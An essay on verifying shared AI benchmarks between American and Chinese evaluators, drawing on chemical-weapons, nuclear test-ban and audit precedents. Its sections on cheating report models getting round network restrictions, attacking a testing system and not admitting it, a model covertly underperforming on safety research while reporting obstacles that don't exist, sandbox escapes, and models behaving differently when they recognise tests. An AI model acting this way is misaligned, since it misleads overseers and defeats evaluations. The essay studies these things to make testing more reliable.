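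In the OPCW's tests, the organisers add chemicals to ordinary material without telling the laboratories which ones. Each laboratory has about two weeks to identify them and confirm its findings with more than one technique. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails the test. To qualify, a laboratory needs good results in three tests in a row, and it has to keep taking the tests afterwards. American, Chinese and Russian laboratories have all qualified. The OPCW also sends real samples, together with control samples, to at least two laboratories so that it doesn't depend on one country's chemists.

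An AI version would use **models with a planted fault**. The neutral host could train an open-weight model to ignore some orders to stop, then run it thousands of times to establish that it disobeys 5% of the time. It would send laboratories this model and an unaltered one without saying which is which. In 300 runs, a competent laboratory should see the altered model disobey about 15 times, and in 95% of such tests the count should be between 8 and 22. A laboratory that sees it disobey only twice probably has a fault in its harness or its grading.

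Training a fault into a model on purpose would give the laboratories a known answer to find, which ordinary benchmark scores don't provide. However, a planted fault may be easier to notice than one that developed by accident. A good result would show that a laboratory can find faults like the planted one, but perhaps not other kinds.

### Measuring the same explosion twice

The United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute much like the one over benchmark harnesses. In 1974 they signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they couldn't agree on how to measure the explosions. The Americans wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and estimate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed it. The Soviet government preferred to estimate the yield from seismic waves recorded far away, which kept foreigners off the test site but required knowledge of the local rock.

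In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions. The first was in Nevada in August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. Each side used both methods on both explosions. Two explosions were too few to establish how accurate either method was in general, but the experiment showed that each side could work at the other's test site. A new protocol in 1990 allowed both methods, and the treaty entered into force that year.

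American and Chinese evaluators could approach the dispute over V4 in the same way, by **swapping harnesses**. Suppose they get these invented results on the same software tasks:

| | American harness | Chinese harness |
|---|---|---|
| American laboratory | 74% | 80% |
| Chinese laboratory | 75% | 81% |

Switching harnesses changes the score by 6 points, while switching laboratories changes it by only 1. The two governments could still disagree about which harness is better, but neither could plausibly blame the gap on the other side's dishonesty or incompetence. If the American laboratory got 74% with both harnesses and the Chinese one got 81% with both, they would have to look for a difference in how the laboratories work.

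### A first comparison with American and Chinese laboratories

A first round could use one open-weight model, preferably an older French one such as Mistral Large, to avoid an argument about whose model to use. CAISI, UK AISI, Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology would be reasonable participants, along with a second American laboratory. Two laboratories from each power would help show whether the differences follow national lines. The comparison could work like this:

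1. The host publishes a hash of the weights, and each laboratory checks that it has the same file.
2. Every laboratory grades the same 200 stored answers. Differences at this stage can come only from the grading.
3. Every laboratory runs the model ten times on 200 questions with a prescribed harness. The questions are the samples that the item writers have already published, so no secrets can leak.
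4. Every laboratory runs the questions again with its own prompts and budget, but the common answer key.
5. All the laboratories publish a hash of their results on the same day and reveal the results a day later, so nobody can copy.

An American and a Chinese engineer could work together at the neutral host's site to produce the reference value from 50 runs. The laboratories' own results would then not affect it.

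Suppose the model always gets 58 of the 200 questions right and 42 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its expected score is 54%. The score of a single run has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 200, or 2.5 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 0.8 points, which gives an expanded uncertainty of about 1.6 points. The expanded uncertainty for the average of the 50 reference runs is about 0.7 points. A laboratory disagrees with the reference if their average scores differ by more than √(1.6² + 0.7²), or about 1.7 points. If the parties used the uncertainty from the choice of questions instead, they would overlook any difference below about 10 points.

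The published table might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Laboratory | Prescribed harness | Deviation | E_n | Own methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 1 | 54.6% | +0.6 | 0.3 | 61% |
| American 2 | 49.8% | −4.2 | −2.4 | 57% |
| British | 53.8% | −0.2 | −0.1 | 62% |
| Chinese 1 | 53.3% | −0.7 | −0.4 | 63% |
| Chinese 2 | 54.9% | +0.9 | 0.5 | 60% |

Four laboratories agree with the reference. The second American laboratory's result is too far off for chance to plausibly explain it, so the laboratory should look for a fault, such as a token limit that cuts off answers. An E_n of 1.1 would be much less worrying, because even if all five laboratories work perfectly, there is roughly a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one will fall outside the limits.

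Results can also be suspiciously close. The averages of five honest laboratories would typically span nearly 2 points. The chance that they would all fall within 0.2 points of one another is about 1 in 4,000, so such a result would suggest that someone had shared the answers.

The last column shows how much the scores depend on elicitation. The laboratories' own methods raised every score, but the results range from 57% to 63%. If two of these laboratories later used their own methods to test different models, a gap of a few points between the models could come entirely from the difference in methods.

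Agreement in the prescribed test would give each government a good reason to accept the other's routine measurements. If a Chinese laboratory had stayed within 1 point of the reference for several rounds, CAISI would have little need to repeat all of that laboratory's tests of open-weight models on similar questions. If the two sides later disputed a 7-point gap, they could also rule out ordinary incompetence and look at the prompts, the budget or the model version.

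Agreement between laboratories wouldn't show that the benchmark measures anything useful. If every laboratory used the hacking task with the misnamed file, they could all get the same score even though it was too low. Matching results on short questions also wouldn't show that the laboratories can run an agent for several hours, where a failed download can ruin an attempt. The parties would need a separate comparison for each type of test, and a new one whenever the harness changed substantially.

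Above all, the laboratories would know they were being compared, and none would have much reason to falsify the score of an old French model. A laboratory could measure that model accurately yet make only a half-hearted effort to bring out the hacking skills of its own country's newest model.

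## Detecting cheating by developers, operators and models

A government may want its own country's model to score low on a hacking test, so that it looks harmless, and high on a mathematics test. It may want the opposite for a rival's model. An operator who shares these aims and runs both tests on both countries' models has a motive to raise two of the four scores and lower the other two.

An inflated score usually drops sharply on new questions. New questions don't reveal a deflated score, because a weakened model does as badly on them as on the old ones. Detecting deflation takes different, less reliable methods.

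### Training on the test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how leaked test questions affect scores. They trained small language models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on text to which they had deliberately added up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the scores, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped almost to the maximum.

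The researchers then reworded some of the problems and put new numbers into others. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics, so their scores fell to practically zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

Evaluators can use the same trick. If the bakery in the first example fills 15 trays instead of 14, the answer changes from 73 to 85. A model that still answers 73 has very probably seen the old version.

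Sampling a model's answers more randomly also helps detect contamination. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1, heavily contaminated models lost up to 97% of their score, while lightly contaminated ones lost about half. One unusual word can be enough to stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution.

These models were thousands of times smaller than today's best and had no real mathematical ability to fall back on. If a strong model had memorised some of the answers, its score would fall much less when the numbers changed. A developer could also train a model on thousands of reworded versions of a leaked question, and testing it with another rewording would then reveal little.

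The item bank gives the parties a check that doesn't depend on rewording. A lottery separated the 200 published samples from the 800 sealed items, so the two sets should be equally hard on average. CAISI's figures for V4 lacked this property, because its public and held-out benchmarks contained different kinds of tasks. Suppose a model scores 72% on the samples and 60% on the sealed items. The standard error of the difference is

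√(0.72 × 0.28 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 800) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for a 12-point gap. The developer has probably trained on the samples. Nothing forbids that, and the 60% still stands, but outsiders should be wary of the scores that this developer reports on public benchmarks.

A leak of the sealed items would show up as an unusually large drop in a model's score from older items to new ones. Each year the bank contains 600 older items and 200 new ones. If most models do 2 points worse on the new items and one model does 15 points worse, that model has an unexplained drop of 13 points, with a standard error of about 4. The comparison with other models matters because the new items may be harder.

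The parties should set a high threshold for investigating drops in a model's score. If they test 20 honest models a year and investigate every unexplained drop of more than two standard errors, they have about a 37% chance of at least one false alarm that year. With a threshold of three standard errors, the chance is below 3%.

Investigators should also rule out faulty software before they accuse anyone of cheating. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used testing program marked about 30% of their benchmark's reference solutions as wrong.

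### Submitting many versions and publishing the best

A developer can inflate its score without seeing any of the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied 243 models on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the one that did best. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller competitor, as the paper discloses.

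They also tried it themselves by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other companies' models could have ranked above one copy and below the other.

The size of the advantage follows from probability. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each measured score is the true score plus a random error. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one error is less than x standard errors. The probability that all 27 errors are less than x is Φ(x)²⁷, and the average size of the largest error is

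27 ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0,

where φ is the bell curve. The developer therefore gains about **two standard errors** by luck. The best of ten versions gains about 1.5 standard errors and the best of three about 0.85.

The scores in the Cohere experiment had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, one standard error is about 10 points, and picking the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would gain about 20 points by chance. Singh and colleagues also simulated this advantage, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

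On the 800 sealed items, a score of 60% has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the best of 27 versions could gain up to 3.5 points by chance. The gain would be smaller if all the versions tended to solve the same questions, because chance would then affect their scores in much the same way.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, without letting developers withdraw any, and cap the number of versions a developer can test at the same time, for instance at three. A shared benchmark could apply both rules by making developers register each submission before it runs. The cap alone would be easy to get around, because a government with ten friendly developers could enter 30 versions. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts it took to get the best one.

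The parties can also retest the winner on new items. If it won by luck, its score should fall back to its true level. This requires writing more items and running the test a second time, but nobody has to prove that the developer did anything wrong.

### Models that cheat on their own

A model can inflate its score without anyone's help. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, July 2026) reports on an AISI study that tested five leading models 475 times each. All five tried to cheat by looking up answers online, getting around network restrictions or probing the testing software. Stronger models didn't cheat more often than weaker ones, so AISI suspects that training matters more than ability.

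Asking the models was little use as a check, because they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Some also wrote down hardly any reasoning for the step in question. UK AISI relies on another model to flag suspicious runs and on people to read them. It treats its figures as a lower bound because the flagging model may miss some cases.

One of the tests was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to attack the institute's testing system. Designers can check for this kind of cheating by planting a few **tasks with no legitimate solution** among the real ones and counting how often a model "solves" them. If it solves 5 out of 20, some of its other successes are probably false too, and the auditor should read the records before anyone publishes the score.

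### Weakened models

On a test for dangerous capabilities, the easiest way for a developer to cheat is to submit a weaker system than its best. It might leave out relevant training, limit how long the model can reason, or add instructions that make the model cautious. A cryptographic commitment or a zero-knowledge proof can show which model ran, but not whether the developer has a stronger one.

Evaluators can look for scores that don't fit together. A model that finds subtle faults in large programs should be at least a fair hacker, so it is suspicious if the model scores very well on programming and very badly on hacking. There may be an innocent explanation, since V4 was much better at some subjects than at others. If evaluators are allowed to alter a copy of the model, they can train it briefly on tasks like the ones it did badly on. If the skill appears after very little training, the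 model probably already had it.

Testers can also repeat the test on the version that customers use. A developer that submitted a weakened model then has to weaken its product too, or explain why the product does better. This doesn't work for models that the developer uses only internally, which may be the most dangerous ones.

The operator who prompts the model should also come from the side that wants a higher score. For a mathematics ranking, that is the developer's side. For a hacking test, it is the rival, whose engineers would have every reason to bring out the model's full ability. But this gives the rival hours of practice with a dangerous model, so the developer may accept it only in the guarded room and for a fixed number of attempts.

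A model can also underperform even when its developer wants it to succeed. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes their follow-up experiment, which used tasks that differed only in their descriptions. The model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the description mentioned safety research and about 16% when it mentioned capabilities work.

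OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy. One of its researchers thinks the model may find such tasks questionable but not want to refuse openly. The cause hardly matters for a benchmark, because the score is too low either way. The parties could describe the same hacking task as a security exercise in half the runs and as a test of dangerous capabilities in the other half, and publish both scores.

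### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only while it is being tested. It affects models from both countries, although researchers measure it in different ways.

Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, put Chinese models and one American model into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. The lab's metric counts cases in which a model recognises the scenario and adjusts its response, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge model then assesses whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (LessWrong, 2026). Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan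 cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's counts of how often six of its models mentioned a test in their written reasoning.

| Model | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Awareness shaped a choice | 43% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Awareness shaped a choice | 36% | cheema |
| Six OpenAI models | Model mentioned a test | 57–84% | Infobae |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Neo Research's metric | nearly 80% | The Next Web |
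| Kimi K2.6 | Neo Research's metric | 60% | The Next Web |
| GLM 5.1 | Neo Research's metric | 39% | The Next Web |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Neo Research's metric | 17% | The Next Web |

Figures are comparable only if they come from the same source. Neo Research tested models that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 have since replaced. It attributes DeepSeek V4's low figure to weaker reasoning rather than better principles, so the figure may well be higher for DeepSeek's next models.

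The UK institute has found a similar trend in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding what they have noticed.

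The effect on behaviour is not obvious. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well the six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 points according to Infobae.

The models often misidentified what the test measured. Some mistook a genuine warning for a planted malicious instruction, which a well-behaved model should ignore. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified the test as one of respecting warnings, and 23% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured did.

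An informal experiment by the LessWrong writer peralice had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The results come from one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. Together with OpenAI's study, they suggest that awareness of being tested can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the model and the test.

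### What a good result is still worth

A good test result can be ambiguous, because the model may have suspected it was being tested. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed computer environment, and gave them tasks that mostly required breaking out. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did.

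A rough calculation suggests that the improvement is mostly real. Awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's audit records and 43% of Mythos 5.2's. If the same shares applied in the sandbox, and a model that noticed the test never broke out, then Mythos 5.1 broke out in 21% / 0.65, or about 32%, of the scenarios it didn't recognise as tests. If Mythos 5.2 were no better in such scenarios, its overall rate would be 0.57 × 32%, or about 18%, far above the observed 3.1%. The assumption about the shares may be wrong, because Mythos 5.2 may have recognised the sandbox much more often than other tests.

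A second calculation shows how much a pass can lose in value. Suppose an evaluator initially sees a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe is

0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3%.

Now suppose an unsafe model recognises 60% of tests and always passes those. It then passes 62% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance that a tested model is unsafe only from 20% to 14%. A failure would still raise the chance to about 66%. **Test recognition therefore removes most of the value of good results, but much less of the value of bad ones.** Even a bad result can mislead if the model failed because it misunderstood the test, as some of OpenAI's models did.

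UK AISI reports that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but says it can't rule out that they behaved this way because they were aware of being tested.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models that did better in the warning test also tended to do better in real use. A shared benchmark might therefore rank two models correctly even if its estimate of how often each one disobeys is wrong.

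OpenAI could check its test against real use because it has its customers' records. American and Chinese developers are unlikely to give such records to a rival government, even with names removed. Each developer could instead run an agreed comparison on its own records and report only the gap between test results and real use, but the other side would have to take that figure on trust.

The parties can more easily **measure sensitivity to the test**. They leave the test out of the prompt in a third of the runs, mention it in another third, and in the rest also state what it measures. If a model obeys orders to stop in 99% of runs under all three conditions, the result is more believable but not conclusive, because the model may have recognised every run as a test. If the rate drops to 80% only when the prompt states what the test measures, the parties know that the score depends on what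 the model infers they want.

### Auditing the operator

The operator can distort a result without altering the model. It can stop a rival's runs early, count technical faults as failures, or try 40 prompts on one model and two on another. An auditor must be able to detect such distortions.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose standards for auditing AI developers. They want auditors to see a model's internals, training process and governance records and to interview staff. They define four AI Assurance Levels. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and the fourth would allow an auditor to rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the two highest levels technically and organisationally unachievable for now.

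Two rival powers would need something like the fourth level before they could trust each other's claims, and they are very unlikely to give each other the access it requires. Auditing an operator takes much less access, none of which reveals how the developer trained the model. The auditor needs the testing software, the settings, the full records and a list of every run the operator started, including those it discarded.

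An auditor's **independence** depends partly on money. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Paying the auditor from the benchmark's common fund would reduce that dependence if the fee were the same whatever the auditor found.

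Brundage and colleagues would have every audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A report on a shared benchmark should also include:

- the model version and the hash that identifies it
- the prompts, budget and number of attempts for each model, so that readers can compare the effort
- every run that the operator discarded, with the reason
- what the auditor asked to see but did not
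- who paid the auditor
- the date or event after which the conclusions no longer apply.

The auditor should also state how large an error it could have missed, because a suspicious government would learn much less from a statement that no irregularities were found. If the auditor checks 60 of 300 results and finds none false, it can be 95% confident that at most 13 of the 300 are false, so the true score could differ from the published one by up to 4.3 percentage points.

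### Would rivals trust a private auditor?

Private auditors can sometimes get access that a foreign government can't. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they may get unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on the assessment. Apollo is to have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports.

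thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. The rules on publication would matter more to a foreign government. OpenAI can ask Apollo to black out confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently. It may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

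These terms could reassure an American customer who already trusts Apollo. A Chinese official would see a conclusion with some of the evidence missing, from an organisation that works under Western law and depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access. None of the four is Chinese. American officials would have the same doubts about a Shanghai firm that vouched for DeepSeek.

The United States and China have already had this dispute over financial auditing. American law requires a US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in New York. For more than a decade, Beijing kept the regulator from fully inspecting such firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly on grounds of state secrecy. Many of these firms belonged to the same global networks that audit American companies, but the United States didn't accept that as a substitute for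 inspection. In 2020 Congress threatened to expel the Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 Beijing let the inspectors in.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The precedent suggests that rivals will trust private auditors about as far as they can **inspect the auditors' work**. Washington also had a threat that Beijing took seriously, but neither power has an obvious equivalent for a voluntary benchmark. Private auditors would be most useful for confirming settings and recounting results, because others can repeat that work. A rival would have much less reason to trust a private auditor's opinion that a company has no stronger model in reserve.

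### Coded samples

The IAEA has a way to get honest measurements from laboratories that belong to governments with a stake in the results. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in a nuclear plant with cotton cloths. Tiny particles of uranium on a cloth can reveal how highly someone has enriched uranium there. The inspectors take several samples from the same place, and the agency replaces the labels with codes and sends samples to laboratories in different countries. A laboratory doesn't know whose plant a sample came from, so it can't tell which result to falsify. It also knows that another laboratory may have a matching sample, which makes falsifying any result risky.

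The auditor of a shared benchmark could treat model answers the same way. It would draw 60 records at random, half from an American model and half from a Chinese one, remove the names and send the records to graders in three countries. It would mix in a few records with a known correct grade, much as the chemical weapons inspectors use control samples. Records are easier to share than swipes, because all three graders can have identical copies.

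Hiding the origin of a record is harder than hiding the origin of a uranium sample, because a model may mention its maker or have a recognisable style. The auditor can check whether the origin is hidden by asking each grader to guess which country's model produced each record. Random guessing would get about 30 of the 60 right, and more than 38 would suggest that the grader can recognise the origin. For secret or dangerous questions, the graders would have to come to the guarded room.

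Coded samples protect the measurement but not its interpretation. In 2003 the agency found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad. The agency had to obtain centrifuge parts from Pakistan for comparison, and it did not report until 2005 that the evidence tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles.

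## Sharing results, settling disputes and starting without a treaty

Nobody seriously disputed that the uranium particles were at Natanz, but it took two years to work out where most of them had come from. Rivals who share a benchmark will have similar arguments about what a score means. They need rules on who sees which evidence, who may draw conclusions from it, and what a government can do if it disputes a result. The worldwide system for detecting nuclear tests has such rules, and scientists from rival blocs spent two decades developing it before there was a treaty.

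### Twenty years of trials

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground like a small earthquake, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record it. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the signals from its first fully contained underground test had reached only 400 kilometres, which would have made a test ban very hard to monitor. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes this episode and the conference of experts that followed in Geneva that summer. The experts agreed on much of the physics, but the Soviets expected about 20 suspicious tremors a year that would need an inspection, while the Americans expected about 100.

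Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded in 1973 that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created a standing Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries. Their task was to specify a monitoring system, and they left negotiating a ban to diplomats.

The group divided the evidence into two levels. **Level I** was a short summary of every signal a station detected, including its arrival time, frequency and strength. Stations routinely sent these summaries to everyone. **Level II** was mainly the full recording, which a station supplied only when someone asked about a particular event. Full recordings were far too large to send routinely in the 1970s, when the group relied on telex lines that carried about 80 bits per second.

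The group then ran three worldwide trials, called GSETT-1, 2 and 3:

- **GSETT-1 (1984)** used Level I summaries, which stations sent mostly over the network that weather services already shared.
- **GSETT-2 (1991)** added full recordings. Experimental data centres in Moscow, Canberra, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington, analysed the data.
- **GSETT-3 (1995–2000)** tested a prototype of a single international centre while diplomats were still negotiating the ban. The trial ended on February 20, 2000, when a permanent centre in Vienna took over, according to North and Stead.

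By 1996, seismic methods for detecting explosions were more developed than those using radioactivity, underwater sound or low-frequency sound in the air. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years, credits this largely to the group's work.

The trials succeeded partly because the scientists practised mainly on natural earthquakes, which embarrassed no government. The closest equivalent for AI is testing an old open-weight model that no government needs to defend. The group also had long mandates and chose its own leaders, so it could plan years ahead.

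The trials alone did not bring about the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which diplomats began to negotiate seriously only after the Cold War. The 1996 treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. A preparatory commission runs the monitoring system anyway. This is encouraging for a benchmark, because it shows that rivals can share measurements for decades without a binding agreement.

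### Shared data, separate verdicts

The full system has 337 stations and laboratories, most of them operating. They send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes the raw data and its own analysis to every member state that wants them. Under the treaty, each state makes the final judgement about an event. The centre can say that a tremor looked unlike an earthquake, but it does not declare that a country has tested a bomb.

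**North Korea's six tests**, from 2006 to 2017, were the easy cases, because North Korea announced them itself. Even so, governments disagreed about the size of the last one. The Vienna centre measured a magnitude of 6.1, and Japan estimated the yield at 160 kilotons. South Korea measured 5.7 and estimated 50 kilotons. One common formula for explosions in hard rock is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 6.1 gives about 158 kilotons and 5.7 gives about 46, so a small difference in the measurement more than tripled the estimated yield. Benchmark scores have a similar problem when someone converts them into months. CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 depended on a further step after the measurement, and other governments should be able to redo that step.

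In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site on the White Sea killed several nuclear workers. Within days, four Russian stations that monitor radioactive particles stopped sending data. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary, which was legally correct because the treaty was not in force. The head of the Vienna organisation reported that the station operators had blamed communication problems. The stations later came back online, and at least two began sending the missing data. Other members could see which stations had stopped transmitting and for how long.

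The third dispute is unresolved. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020 and using a method that muffles the signal. China denied it. The Vienna organisation said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small tremors twelve seconds apart that day, but that it could not determine the cause from these data alone. It added that its network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that these tremors were far below that level.

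Another American official put the magnitude at 2.75. The formula above converts that to only about 5 tonnes, though it is very rough for such small events. But an explosion in a large underground cavity can produce a signal up to about 70 times weaker, so the same tremor could in principle come from a blast of more than 300 tonnes. The shared data therefore fit both an innocent explanation and the American accusation, but other governments could at least examine the recordings themselves instead of relying on American or Chinese claims.

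### Who gets the transcripts

A shared benchmark could use the same two levels. The Level I summary would list the result for each test item, with a code number in place of the question. Level II would be the full transcript of what the model did.

| Evidence | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, margins of error, model versions, budgets and discarded runs | Everyone | On a date fixed in advance |
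| Result for each coded item | Participating governments | The same day |
| Transcripts of released models on harmless items | Participating governments, then everyone once the items retire | As soon as each run ends |
| Transcripts with dangerous questions, or from unreleased models | The auditor and agreed graders, in the guarded room | On request |

Item results are more useful than they may seem. Suppose one model solves 480 of 800 items and another solves 456, a gap of 3 percentage points. A reader who has only the totals would calculate a standard error of about 2.5 points and conclude that the gap could easily be due to chance. The item results might show that both models solved the same 416 items, and that the first solved another 64 alone and the second another 40. The standard error of the gap is then

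√(64 + 40 − 24²/800) / 800 ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 points, so chance is a much less likely explanation. With item results, a Chinese laboratory could also have refitted the statistical model behind CAISI's rating of V4.

For some subjects, even coded results reveal too much. If a hacking test has ten items on industrial control systems and a model solves nine of them, an adversary learns what to use the model for. For dangerous subjects, governments should receive only the total score.

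The Canadian AI Safety Institute discusses the same trade-off in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026). According to UK AISI's summary, the paper argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would withhold sensitive details such as test data on weapons or cyberattacks and ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

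This is sensible advice for institutes that mostly trust one another, but between rivals, an operator could call any awkward transcript sensitive. The parties should agree on the categories of secret material before the test and let the auditor decide whether a transcript belongs in one. They should also publish how many transcripts they withheld, so that readers can see when a difference needs explaining, such as 4% withheld for one country's model and 30% for the other's.

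Governments may also try to stop publication. CAISI was reportedly told in June 2026 to pause its evaluation reports, which shows how quickly this can happen to a national institute. The auditor's fixed release date makes it harder to block results. A public register of planned tests would also help, because a missing result would then be as visible as the silent Russian stations. A run whose records never arrive should count as missing, because counting it as a pass would reward whoever lost the records.

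### Who may announce a verdict

The auditor should announce only measurements and leave governments to announce conclusions in their own names. For example, the auditor might report that a model disobeyed an order to stop in 3 of 300 runs, and that the true rate could be as high as about 2.6% in the situations tested. The US government could then call the model unsafe while the Chinese government called it acceptable, but neither could present that judgment as the benchmark's result.

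This separation protects the auditor. If it had to declare models safe or dangerous, a country that disliked the verdict would have a strong motive to attack it or leave. But importing countries may not know which government to believe, and a Kenyan ministry without its own testing staff needs more than raw scores. The Vienna centre helps member states with the same problem by providing standard analyses and training their specialists. The benchmark's auditor could publish a short explanation of what conclusions each score supports and train officials to read it.

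The auditor should also state a detection limit, as the Vienna organisation did for the 2020 tremors. Even 300 runs without any disobedience can't rule out a disobedience rate of 0.2%, so an official who announced that the test had found "no risk" would be overstating the result.

When a government announces a conclusion, it should name the results it relied on and publish any conversion, such as points into months. If it also relied on secret intelligence, it should say that its conclusion rests partly on evidence from outside the benchmark, so that others don't waste time looking for that evidence in the transcripts.

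### How to demand a rerun

The test-ban treaty has a procedure for suspicions that data can't settle. A state can ask another for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. It can also request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve it. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) explains that a conference of all member states would elect the council from different regions. The council can make a state pay if its request was frivolous. None of this applies until the treaty is in force, so nobody could demand an inspection of the Chinese site.

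If a benchmark is run mainly by two powers, each should have a right to a small number of reruns, perhaps two a year, and pay for any further ones that find no fault. Putting rerun requests to a vote would work badly, because each power would block the other's.

The rules must also prevent a developer from using reruns to improve its luck. Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation σ of 2.5 points. A developer that always demands a rerun and keeps the better score gains, on average,

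σ / √π ≈ 1.4 points.

If the new score always replaces the old one, the developer can still gain about 1 point by demanding a rerun only when the first score was below the model's true average. Averaging the two scores cuts that gain to 0.5 points. So the official result after a rerun should be the average, unless the auditor finds a fault that invalidates the first run. Both scores should stay on record.

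Parties can raise most technical complaints before they see any scores. The operators would first circulate a log of failed downloads, cut-off answers and other faults, and each party would have a week to object. A complaint at that stage is more credible because nobody yet knows whom it will help. If the auditor agrees that the harness was faulty, the operators should rerun every affected model, including those whose developers didn't complain.

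A rerun requires the same model, but the server is no longer available after a test in the guarded room. Developers would therefore have to keep the committed version for an agreed period, perhaps a year, and the operators would compare its hash with the published one. If a developer complains but can't supply that version, the first score stands. If a rival complains and the developer can't supply it, the published result should be labeled "unconfirmed".

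If the two runs differ by more than chance would explain and nobody can find the reason, the auditor should publish both results and say that the difference is unexplained and the test inconclusive. This would be more useful to other governments than a forced verdict.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

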